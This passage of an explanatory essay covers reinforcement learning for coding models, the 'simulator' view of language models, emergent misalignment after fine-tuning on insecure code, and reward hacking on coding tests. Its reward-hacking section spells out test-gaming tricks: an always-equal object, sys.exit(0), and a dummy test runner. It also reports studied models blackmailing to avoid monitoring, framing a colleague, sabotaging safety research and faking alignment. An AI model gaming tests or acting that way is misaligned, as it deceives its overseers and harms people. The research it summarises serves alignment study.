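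The gain from reinforcement learning is harder to isolate for Meta's Code World Model. The model solved 43% of SWE-bench Verified before the final stage of reinforcement learning. The finished model's headline score is 65.8%, but for that score it wrote several candidate repairs and submitted the one that ranked highest. The 43% also depends heavily on earlier reinforcement learning. Meta had trained an earlier version with rewards, collected its successful attempts, and trained the original model to predict them token by token. Over three rounds, the score rose from 30% to 37% to 43%. Without training on these attempts, the model solved hardly any tasks because it kept making formatting errors.

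*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides a comparison with a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised its HumanEval score from 58.5% to 78.0–84.2%, depending on the run, and its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, from 44.1% to 56.1–62.2%. But the training runs used mathematics, web and chat prompts, and apparently none rewarded code for passing tests. Probably the base model could already write many of these programs and training made it do so more consistently, since practice in mathematics is unlikely to have taught it much about Python.

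### New ability or greater reliability?

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 80% of the time afterwards, it has become far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, doesn't distinguish this kind of gain from an ability to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues therefore compared models on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, using large values of k such as 256. If reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the starting model when both have hundreds of attempts.

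In most of their experiments, it solved fewer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 821 mathematics problems that were not part of its training:

| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is almost three times as likely as the starting model to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it solves about 43 fewer problems when each model gets 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the starting model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve.

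They found the same pattern for code. Code-R1, a model trained on 12,000 programming problems, did better than its starting model when given few attempts per problem and worse when given many. On about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the starting model solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20. Code-R1 solved only one problem that the starting model didn't, and failed four that the starting model solved. However, both of their comparisons for code began with models that had already been through some post-training, so they don't measure the full effect of post-training on a base model.

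Two later studies found that reinforcement learning rarely lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level math problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models on mathematics and physics. Most of the gains came from finishing the answer before the token limit or making fewer mistakes. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

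#### Why a trained model can lose problems

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, examined where the losses come from. The starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Training helped with hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

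When k is large, pass@k is very sensitive to changes in how often a model solves problems it rarely gets right. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%. Such drops can noticeably lower pass@256 while hardly changing pass@1.

The same study shows that many published comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. When Yang retested nine public models, only one narrowly met the statistical standard for being ahead of its starting model with few attempts and behind it with many, and none did after a correction for testing so many models. Token limits also affected the results, because starting models tend to write longer answers and a tight limit cuts off more of those. One trained model never fell behind its starting model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, though it clearly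 did with 32,000. But when Yang trained models under controlled conditions and gave them up to 4,096 attempts, all four fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind.

### Programs that the starting model never found

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from code. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based their experiment on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. They invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a certain sequence of colours.

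The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with all-or-nothing rewards did not improve it, as expected when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore first trained it for about 100 steps with partial credit for each test passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

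This result rules out the claim that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that already turn up in a reasonable number of samples. But the puzzles in this family are very similar, and a single method may solve all of them. In other tests, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but usually failed when a task needed a different kind of solution. They conclude that reinforcement learning can either strengthen existing solutions or produce new ones, depending on the rewards, training data and task difficulty.

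Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on ordinary contest problems. They trained a model with reinforcement learning in two stages, first to judge whether a given program was correct and then to write programs.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | about 20% | 57–59% |
| After learning to judge programs | about 26% | 57–59% |
| After learning to write programs | about 38% | about 73% |

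Learning to write programs raised pass@256 by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 70 of the 456 problems, while learning to judge them improved only reliability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contest programming may give a stronger training signal than mathematics, because a problem has many possible solutions and the tests check each one by running it.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a gain on a related task, writing computer-checkable conditions that a program's result must satisfy. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

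Both experiments started from models that had been trained to imitate chosen examples. Training on a small set of examples may have made those models' answers less varied, which would lower their pass@256. Part of the later gain could then come from recovering solutions that the original base model would have found. A comparison with the base model would settle this, though a base model may fail only because it doesn't format its answers properly.

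Longer training is another possible explanation for the conflicting results. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported progress on letter puzzles where its starting model was weak. Chen Yang later tested the ProRL model on 1,060 mathematics problems that were not in the training set of a closely related model. The ProRL model fell behind its starting model when each was allowed somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts per problem. Longer training also lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment. More training doesn't seem to be enough unless it also leads the model to try things it would not have tried otherwise.

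*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models. However, some of the new ability comes from the teacher rather than from trial and error.

Interaction may also help, because a model that can use tools can act on what it learns during an attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the model gained the ability to answer five and lost the ability to answer one. This is weak evidence, because the model also gained three and lost three on 100 mathematics problems that the training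 was not meant to affect. The experiment also didn't involve code.

### What many attempts can and can't show

Results at large values of k are more informative for code than for mathematics. A model can guess a numerical answer after faulty reasoning, but it will rarely write a program that passes thorough tests by luck. If the tests are weak, though, a model given hundreds of attempts may write an incorrect program that passes them.

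A more basic difficulty is that no number of failures proves a model can't solve a problem. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be about 2%. Because the softmax gives every token some probability, a model gives every possible program some probability too. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct program. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their starting models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. A "new" solution can therefore only mean one that was previously too improbable to turn up in practice. By this standard, Sun and colleagues' model learned something new, because its starting model failed in all 12,800 attempts on the test puzzles.

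The distinction also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, completes the job in 0.08% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the job in 36% of attempts. Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do can therefore raise its success rate on such a job from almost zero to more than a third.

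Research so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable, but can also produce new solutions to programming problems when the rewards guide the model toward them. These experiments used models with at most 36 billion weights, so the size of each effect in the largest commercial models is unknown.

### Trained with execution, used without it

A model that can't run code in a chat window may still have learned from millions of runs during training, because the effects of training stay in the weights. Developers use execution in training in two ways, and Meta used both for its Code World Model. On contest problems, the model had a single attempt and never saw the test results, but the training software ran its program and used the results to adjust the weights. On software repair tasks, the model could run commands itself and read the output, for up to 128 turns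 per task.

Zhang and colleagues trained the ByteDance model to judge whether programs were correct, using 160,000 examples that they had labelled by running them. The model had to judge by reasoning alone, and it typically used about 10,000 tokens to trace the program and look for inputs that would break it. By the end, it was right about 89% of the time.

They then had a version of the model write solutions, judge them and revise them, without running any code. The model solved about 34% of AetherCode problems in a single attempt. With 16 parallel lines of work and up to 16 rounds of revision in each, it solved about 61%, compared with 46% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. This took an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. The model had learned to find errors through training that involved running code, and it could then find many of them without running any. So if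 a product can't run code, we can't conclude that its model learned to program only from text.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

GPT-3's coding ability in 2020 was a product of next-token prediction, since nobody had rewarded the model for writing code that worked. Calling it "simply" a product of prediction is less accurate, because predicting code well can also require some knowledge of what programs do.

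For a model like the Code World Model, the description is wrong even before reinforcement learning begins. Meta ran programs to create the execution traces and agent records in its pretraining text. Some of its later training examples contain reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned through reinforcement learning. The model learned all of this by predicting the next token, but much of that text was not ordinary human writing. Yue and colleagues found that training on another model's reasoning, called distillation, can raise a model above its original limit even at large k. A developer can therefore transfer the results of reinforcement learning to another model through next-token prediction alone.

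Most of a 2026 model's knowledge of programming languages, libraries and common algorithms probably still comes from next-token prediction. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information about a whole program. That is far too little to teach a model the contents of a software library, but it can be enough to teach it which of the programs it might write will work.

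## Does starting as a text predictor make a coding model safer?

Reinforcement learning from executed tests rewards a model for an outcome, a program that passes. Pretraining only trains a model to predict text that already exists. These predictions can't change the text or anything else in the world, so pretraining does not directly favour a model that tries to influence people, gain resources or avoid being switched off.

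Some people argue that a coding model is safer because it began as a text predictor. They reason that it has learned to match text, not to bring about outcomes, and therefore has no aims of its own.

### Simulated authors

The best-known case for this view is the 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a writer who uses the name janus. *Janus Simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains janus's comparison of a language model to physics: the model governs how texts play out, much as physics governs how events do. A text can contain characters with aims, such as a chess player who wants to win, but on this view the aims belong to the characters, not to the model. The model would just as readily continue a text about a player who wants to lose.

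The article also retells janus's story about a user who got a poor answer from a model, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. The model had first been continuing a text that contained the question, and a poor answer was a believable continuation. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has described language models as "predictive models", and *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* treats his account and janus's as equivalent.

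The argument implies that a pure predictor would not put a backdoor in a login page to further a plan of its own. But it might well write one if the file so far looked like the work of a programmer who would. So even if the argument is right, a model without aims can produce harmful code.

### Why predicting can be harder than imitating

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer of the line "3599, 59, 61" only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the line is given 3599 first and has to factor it. For primes with hundreds of digits, multiplying is still easy, but no known method of factoring the product is practical on ordinary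 computers.

Similarly, a programmer can get the expected results in a unit test by running the code, but a model has to predict them without running it. Programmers also make mistakes without trying, but to predict a particular mistake, a model may need to know both the correct code and how that programmer tends to go wrong.

Yudkowsky writes in the essay that the prediction task is harder than "being an actual human". One commenter objects that being a human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do better at it. Even if the commenter is right, the loss keeps falling as prediction improves beyond the level of any human author. Whether a particular model gets that far also depends on its size and design.

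Yudkowsky's argument is about ability, so it doesn't refute the claim that a predictor has no aims. But it makes that claim less reassuring, because a model needs some grasp of skilled and determined people's plans to predict what they write. It could then write competent plans for a harmful character as well as a harmless one.

### Codex with bugs in its prompt

Chen and colleagues tested how Codex responds to bad code. They wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that runs one too few times, for each of 30 HumanEval problems. They then had Codex solve 158 HumanEval problems using three versions of the prompt. One version included three correct worked examples before the problem, another included three buggy ones, and the third had no examples. Some prompts also had a comment before the new problem telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

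Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. The instruction helped only a little. Codex also did clearly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

We would expect this from a good predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that careless programmers wrote 20% of all files and get half of their functions wrong, while careful programmers wrote the rest and get 5% wrong. The functions already in a file are then evidence about its author, and Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

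| Functions already in the file | Author is careless | Next function is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 14% |
| three correct | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| three wrong | 99.6% | 50% |

After three wrong functions, a model that matches these probabilities will write another wrong one half the time, even though it can do much better. A larger model may detect subtle bugs more reliably and adjust to them more strongly, which would explain why the gap grows with size.

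Chen and colleagues call this behaviour misalignment, which they define as giving an output the user doesn't want despite being able to give a better one and to tell which of the two the user wants. The results after correct examples are good evidence that Codex could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because Chen and colleagues only assumed that it would be easy to fine-tune Codex to recognise the instruction. The buggy prompts may instead have confused the model, though Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely because GitHub is full of similar bugs.

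The experiment supports the view that Codex was a predictor matching its context, and it showed no sign of a hostile aim. But a model without aims of its own isn't trying to help its user either. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist and perhaps get worse with more data and larger models. They also describe a more dangerous possibility under a different objective, in which a very capable model trained on user approval writes code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

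### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on bad code can affect much more than the code it writes. They used ordinary next-token prediction to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by an assistant's answer that contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, it claimed that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

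*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not make models misaligned, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The cause was therefore not fine-tuning alone or insecure code alone. The model became misaligned when it was trained on text in which the assistant gave users vulnerable code without telling them.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. They asked each model eight of Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o rate how well aligned the answers were, from 0 to 100:

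| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The scores fell sharply in all four cases. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores somewhat, so part of their drop comes from fine-tuning in general. Excluding that part, insecure code still accounts for a drop of 21 points in Qwen3 and 30 in Qwen3.5. The scores are average ratings by another language model, and they don't measure what share of the answers was harmful.

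Other kinds of text can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with insecure code and then with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice didn't have this effect. All the sets of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the advice. Models trained on code also tended to answer with more code, which didn't count as misaligned.

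### Why code changes answers on other subjects

The leading explanation resembles the example of careful and careless programmers. In pretraining, a model learns to write as many different characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. An assistant that secretly gives its users vulnerable code is more believable as a malicious or sarcastic character than as a helpful one. Fine-tuning on such code makes that character more likely, and the character also has opinions about subjects other than code. The bad examples in Codex's prompt affected only its response to that prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

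This explains why the educational version was harmless, since a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a class that asked for it.

#### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues found support for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, which produced 2.1 million features. They picked the thousand or so whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each one to test its effect.

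Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a probe could provide.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features become less active, and that restoring some of them can make a misaligned model behave well again. Weakening those features in the original model often had little effect, so losing them is probably not the whole cause of the misalignment.

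In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of persona features in a million web documents from an open pretraining collection. They found documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. It seems to matter whose words the model learns to predict, since villainous replies to instructions, unlike stories about villains, teach it that the assistant is a villain.

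#### Other explanations

Fine-tuning might instead weaken the model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. If this were the whole explanation, fine-tuning should have had little effect on a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, but not to refuse harmful ones. Before the experiment, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning.

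Costa and Vicente propose that the model's ability to keep characters apart also deteriorates. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. When they asked the same character the same question again, the answers were also less consistent than before fine-tuning, by 75% on average after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, which makes this the weaker part of their evidence.

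The models in these experiments had all learned to act as assistants before fine-tuning. The results therefore show how further training on prediction affects an assistant, but not how it would affect a base model, which has only been trained to predict text.

### Learning to cheat on coding tests

Misaligned behaviour can also spread when developers reward a model instead of giving it examples to predict. When Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong or insecure answers, the model became misaligned in many areas. In their written reasoning, such models sometimes took on the role of a "bad boy" or another character other than ChatGPT. Because a reward contains so little information, Wang and colleagues take the spread of misalignment as a sign that the model already contained the misaligned character in some form and that training could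 easily bring it out.

A grader that rewards wrong answers is artificial, but coding tests can reward dishonest programs by accident. Suppose a test checks that `f([3, 1, 2]) == 3`. A model can pass it without finding the largest number if its function returns an object of this type:

```
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

A model can pass a test that expects 3 by returning an object whose equality check always returns true. A simpler trick is to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program and reports success before any test has run. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking.

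In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks in the company's coding tasks then misbehaved much more widely. They cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because they lack access to Claude's weights and Anthropic's training tasks.

#### Attempts to reproduce the result

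Jose and Stastny (2026) got a similar result in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They changed the tests for 103 contest problems so that passing required wrong answers, and the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt contained hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations unrelated to the contest problems. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, after which the firm would expand the assistant's role. An automated auditor also tested the models in 101 other scenarios. Misalignment rose at about the time the models began cheating, but not in the runs where they never learned to cheat.

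At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a less consistent effect. They tried four open models with between 7 and 120 billion weights. The models learned about the tricks either from the prompt, which also told them not to use the tricks, or from artificial documents before reinforcement learning. These are some of the most misaligned runs:

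| Model | Source of the tricks | Average of six evaluations | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | documents | 5.7% | 15% |

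Most of the misalignment in the Olmo models comes from one scenario, about framing a colleague. The 65% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo 7B also became somewhat more misaligned when it went through the same training without an opportunity to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov found no wider misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with many different loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it looked for a way around the tests. In one set of tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more often on new kinds of tasks. Yet their misalignment scores stayed near zero on the same six evaluations that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except for one evaluation that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training.

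In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

#### Possible reasons for the difference

The choice of models can't fully explain the negative result. When Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned the same two models on examples of bad behaviour, as Betley and colleagues had done, both became broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model which encounters many different loopholes learns a collection of separate tricks, while a model that repeats one or two may adopt the role of a cheater. Artificial documents about reward hacking might also teach a model to treat all the tricks as one trait and associate it with bad characters. But they concede that their training may simply have been too weak.

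A model's written reasoning may also affect how misaligned it becomes. Golechha and colleagues found more misalignment when a model reasoned openly about its cheating. When they penalized the model for drifting from its starting version, it still cheated, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and it was less misaligned elsewhere.

### Preventing the spread

The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes. Jose and Stastny repaired the tests in their tasks, and models trained on the repaired tasks did not become more misaligned. But finding every loophole in a large collection of tasks is hard, as the dummy program in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment illustrates. MacDiarmid and colleagues also had success with safety training across many kinds of situations and with inoculation prompting.

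In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but in Jose and Stastny's experiment its misalignment stayed about as low as in models that had never cheated. The explanation in terms of characters fits this result for the same reason it fits the educational version of the insecure code. If the developers allow a trick, using it doesn't suggest a bad character. Golechha and colleagues saw no such benefit. In their experiment, a prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, but they acknowledge that their rates were too low and uncertain to conclude much.

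Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the same message in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Part of the difference was there before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model more willing to use blackmail.

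Despite this failure, documents can influence later training. In another experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it began to cite consequences more often to justify its moral choices. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but can't easily override one that pretraining has established, in this case between cheating and being bad. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and many more documents might work better. Still, their result is a reason not to rely on a model's statements about its own values when predicting how further training will change it.

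Correcting a misaligned model can take surprisingly little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 200 harmless examples and fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

### What the training objective predicts

We can predict some of a model's behaviour well from its pretraining objective. Chen and colleagues reasoned from this objective that Codex would continue confused code with more confused code, regardless of its ability, and their experiment with buggy examples supported this. The objective also gives us reason to expect that a base model won't look for loopholes in its tests unless the text it is continuing suggests it, because pretraining never rewarded the model for passing tests.

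The training objective is a poor guide to how a model will generalise from later training. Betley and colleagues used the same objective to train models on insecure code with and without an educational purpose, and only the code without that purpose made them broadly misaligned. In Yudelson and Ivanov's work, two models became broadly misaligned through next-token prediction but not through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, so prediction was the less safe objective for both.

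Developers adjust a language model's weights to meet a training objective, but the resulting network can work in ways that the objective doesn't describe. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says that although its title calls GPTs predictors, the essay establishes only that they are trained on a prediction task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with people, who at one level of description also predict what they will sense next. People clearly have aims, so calling something a predictor doesn't by itself show that it has none.

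The argument in *Simulators* may still be right about base models. But the coding models of 2026 have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes, so the fact that they started as text predictors is not evidence that they lack aims. Pretraining still affects their behavior, because during it they learned about the helpful and malicious characters that later training can bring out.

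## What changes when a model can run the code it writes?

Giving a model execution access leaves its weights unchanged, but the text it continues from then includes the results of its own programs.

### One cycle of a coding agent

Take the faulty prime test that Codex wrote, which reports that 1 is prime. A coding agent that has saved this function in a file might write a test for it and then the command `pytest test_prime.py`, which starts a common tool for running Python tests. The surrounding program runs the command, and the tool's report includes these lines:

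```
E   assert True == False
E    +  where True = is_prime(1)
```

The surrounding program adds the report to the model's context, the text from which the model predicts its next token. A likely continuation is now a correction, such as a line that returns `False` for every number below 2, rather than a message that the function is finished. The model then requests another test run and gives its final answer if the test passes. The information from the runs exists only in the context.

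*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) describes several designs that differ in how the model acts: ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, CodeAct has the model act by writing executable code, and SWE-agent gives it a special interface for searching and editing files and running tests.

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 published records of agents repairing software and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The average ranged from 2 for one agent using GPT-5.2 to almost 19 for another using Claude Sonnet 4. About 58% of the runs succeeded, and late runs succeeded more often than early ones. An early failure can be useful, because agents often run a program to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it.

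### Choosing among many attempts

Running code can help even if the model never receives the results. Suppose each program a model writes has a 20% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten programs is correct is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Someone with perfect tests can run all ten programs and keep one that passes, which raises the success rate from 20% to 89%.

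Chen and colleagues measured this effect with Codex-S, the version of Codex that they had fine-tuned on correct functions:

| How they chose the program | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|
| only one program to choose from | 37.7% |
| highest average log-probability among 100 | 44.5% |
| passes the unit tests, among 100 | 77.5% |

Selecting programs by the model's own confidence raised the share of problems solved by about 7 percentage points, and selecting them by tests raised it by about 40. For 22.5% of the problems, the 100 programs included no correct one to select. If each attempt had had a 37.7% chance of success on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

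The 77.5% is also the best that selection could achieve, because the same tests were used to pick the program and to grade it. A programmer who asks for a new function usually doesn't have a finished set of tests for it.

Imperfect tests lower the success rate considerably. Suppose the tests accept all correct programs but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, an average of 20 correct ones and 8 wrong ones would pass, so only 71% of the passing programs would be correct. With ten attempts, the success rate would be about 69%, compared with 89% if the tests were perfect. More attempts wouldn't raise it above 71% unless the tests also improved.

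### Repairing a failed program

Instead of discarding failed programs, as selection does, an agent can try to fix them. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had a model write a program, ran the program on the tests and gave the model the error message. The model then explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. Because each repair is also another attempt, they compared this method with generating the same total number of programs from scratch.

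When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts for problems from APPS and repaired each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times what it achieved by writing fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs each, the ratio fell to 0.97. Writing many different drafts makes it more likely that one is close to correct, which seems to help more than repeatedly repairing the same draft. GPT-4 was also mediocre at explaining its own mistakes. When human programmers explained them instead, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

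Newer models repair their code more successfully. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google up to four chances to correct each program. Their HumanEval scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points, mostly in the first two rounds. The largest gain, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, is partly an artefact because the model's written reasoning sometimes interfered with the software that extracted its code, lowering its initial score.

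The models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program refers to something it never defined, but only about 45% of errors in which the program ran but gave a wrong result. The message for a name error contains the missing name. A failed test shows that a result is wrong, but the model still has to work out why.

When Arimbur compared repair with five fresh attempts, the smallest of four models did better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%), two larger ones did better with repair, and the fourth did equally well with both. The differences were only a few problems. The fresh attempts also used a higher temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the error message helped.

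*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used a kind of placebo to separate these effects. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the model got only the original task again. In another, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong, without any details. A third condition added the test output, and a fourth also asked the model to diagnose the failure in words.

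| Weights | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they weren't shown their failed programs. Depending on the model and condition, models shown a failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Verma calls this anchoring. The harm from seeing the failed program shrank as the model's first attempts improved, probably because a better first attempt is a better starting point for a repair.

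The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try and 68.8% after retries with test output. A study without the fresh-attempt condition would have attributed this 12-point gain to feedback and reached the opposite conclusion. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, one retry with the failing examples raised the score of the much larger Qwen3-235B from 37.8% to 42.7%, but 274 tasks got worse while 385 improved. Some of this gain may also come simply from a second try.

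Researchers disagree about how much the content of the feedback helps small models. Verma's models showed no statistically significant improvement when given the test output instead of the bare notice. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small models, attributes the benefit of feedback to criticism based on execution rather than to seeing the failed program again.

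### Facts the model can't predict

Even a model that predicted the output of every program perfectly would need to know the program's inputs. It can't deduce which version of a library a customer has installed, whether a certain file exists, or what a database returned this morning. A short command can find out:

```
python -c "import numpy; print(numpy.__version__)"
```

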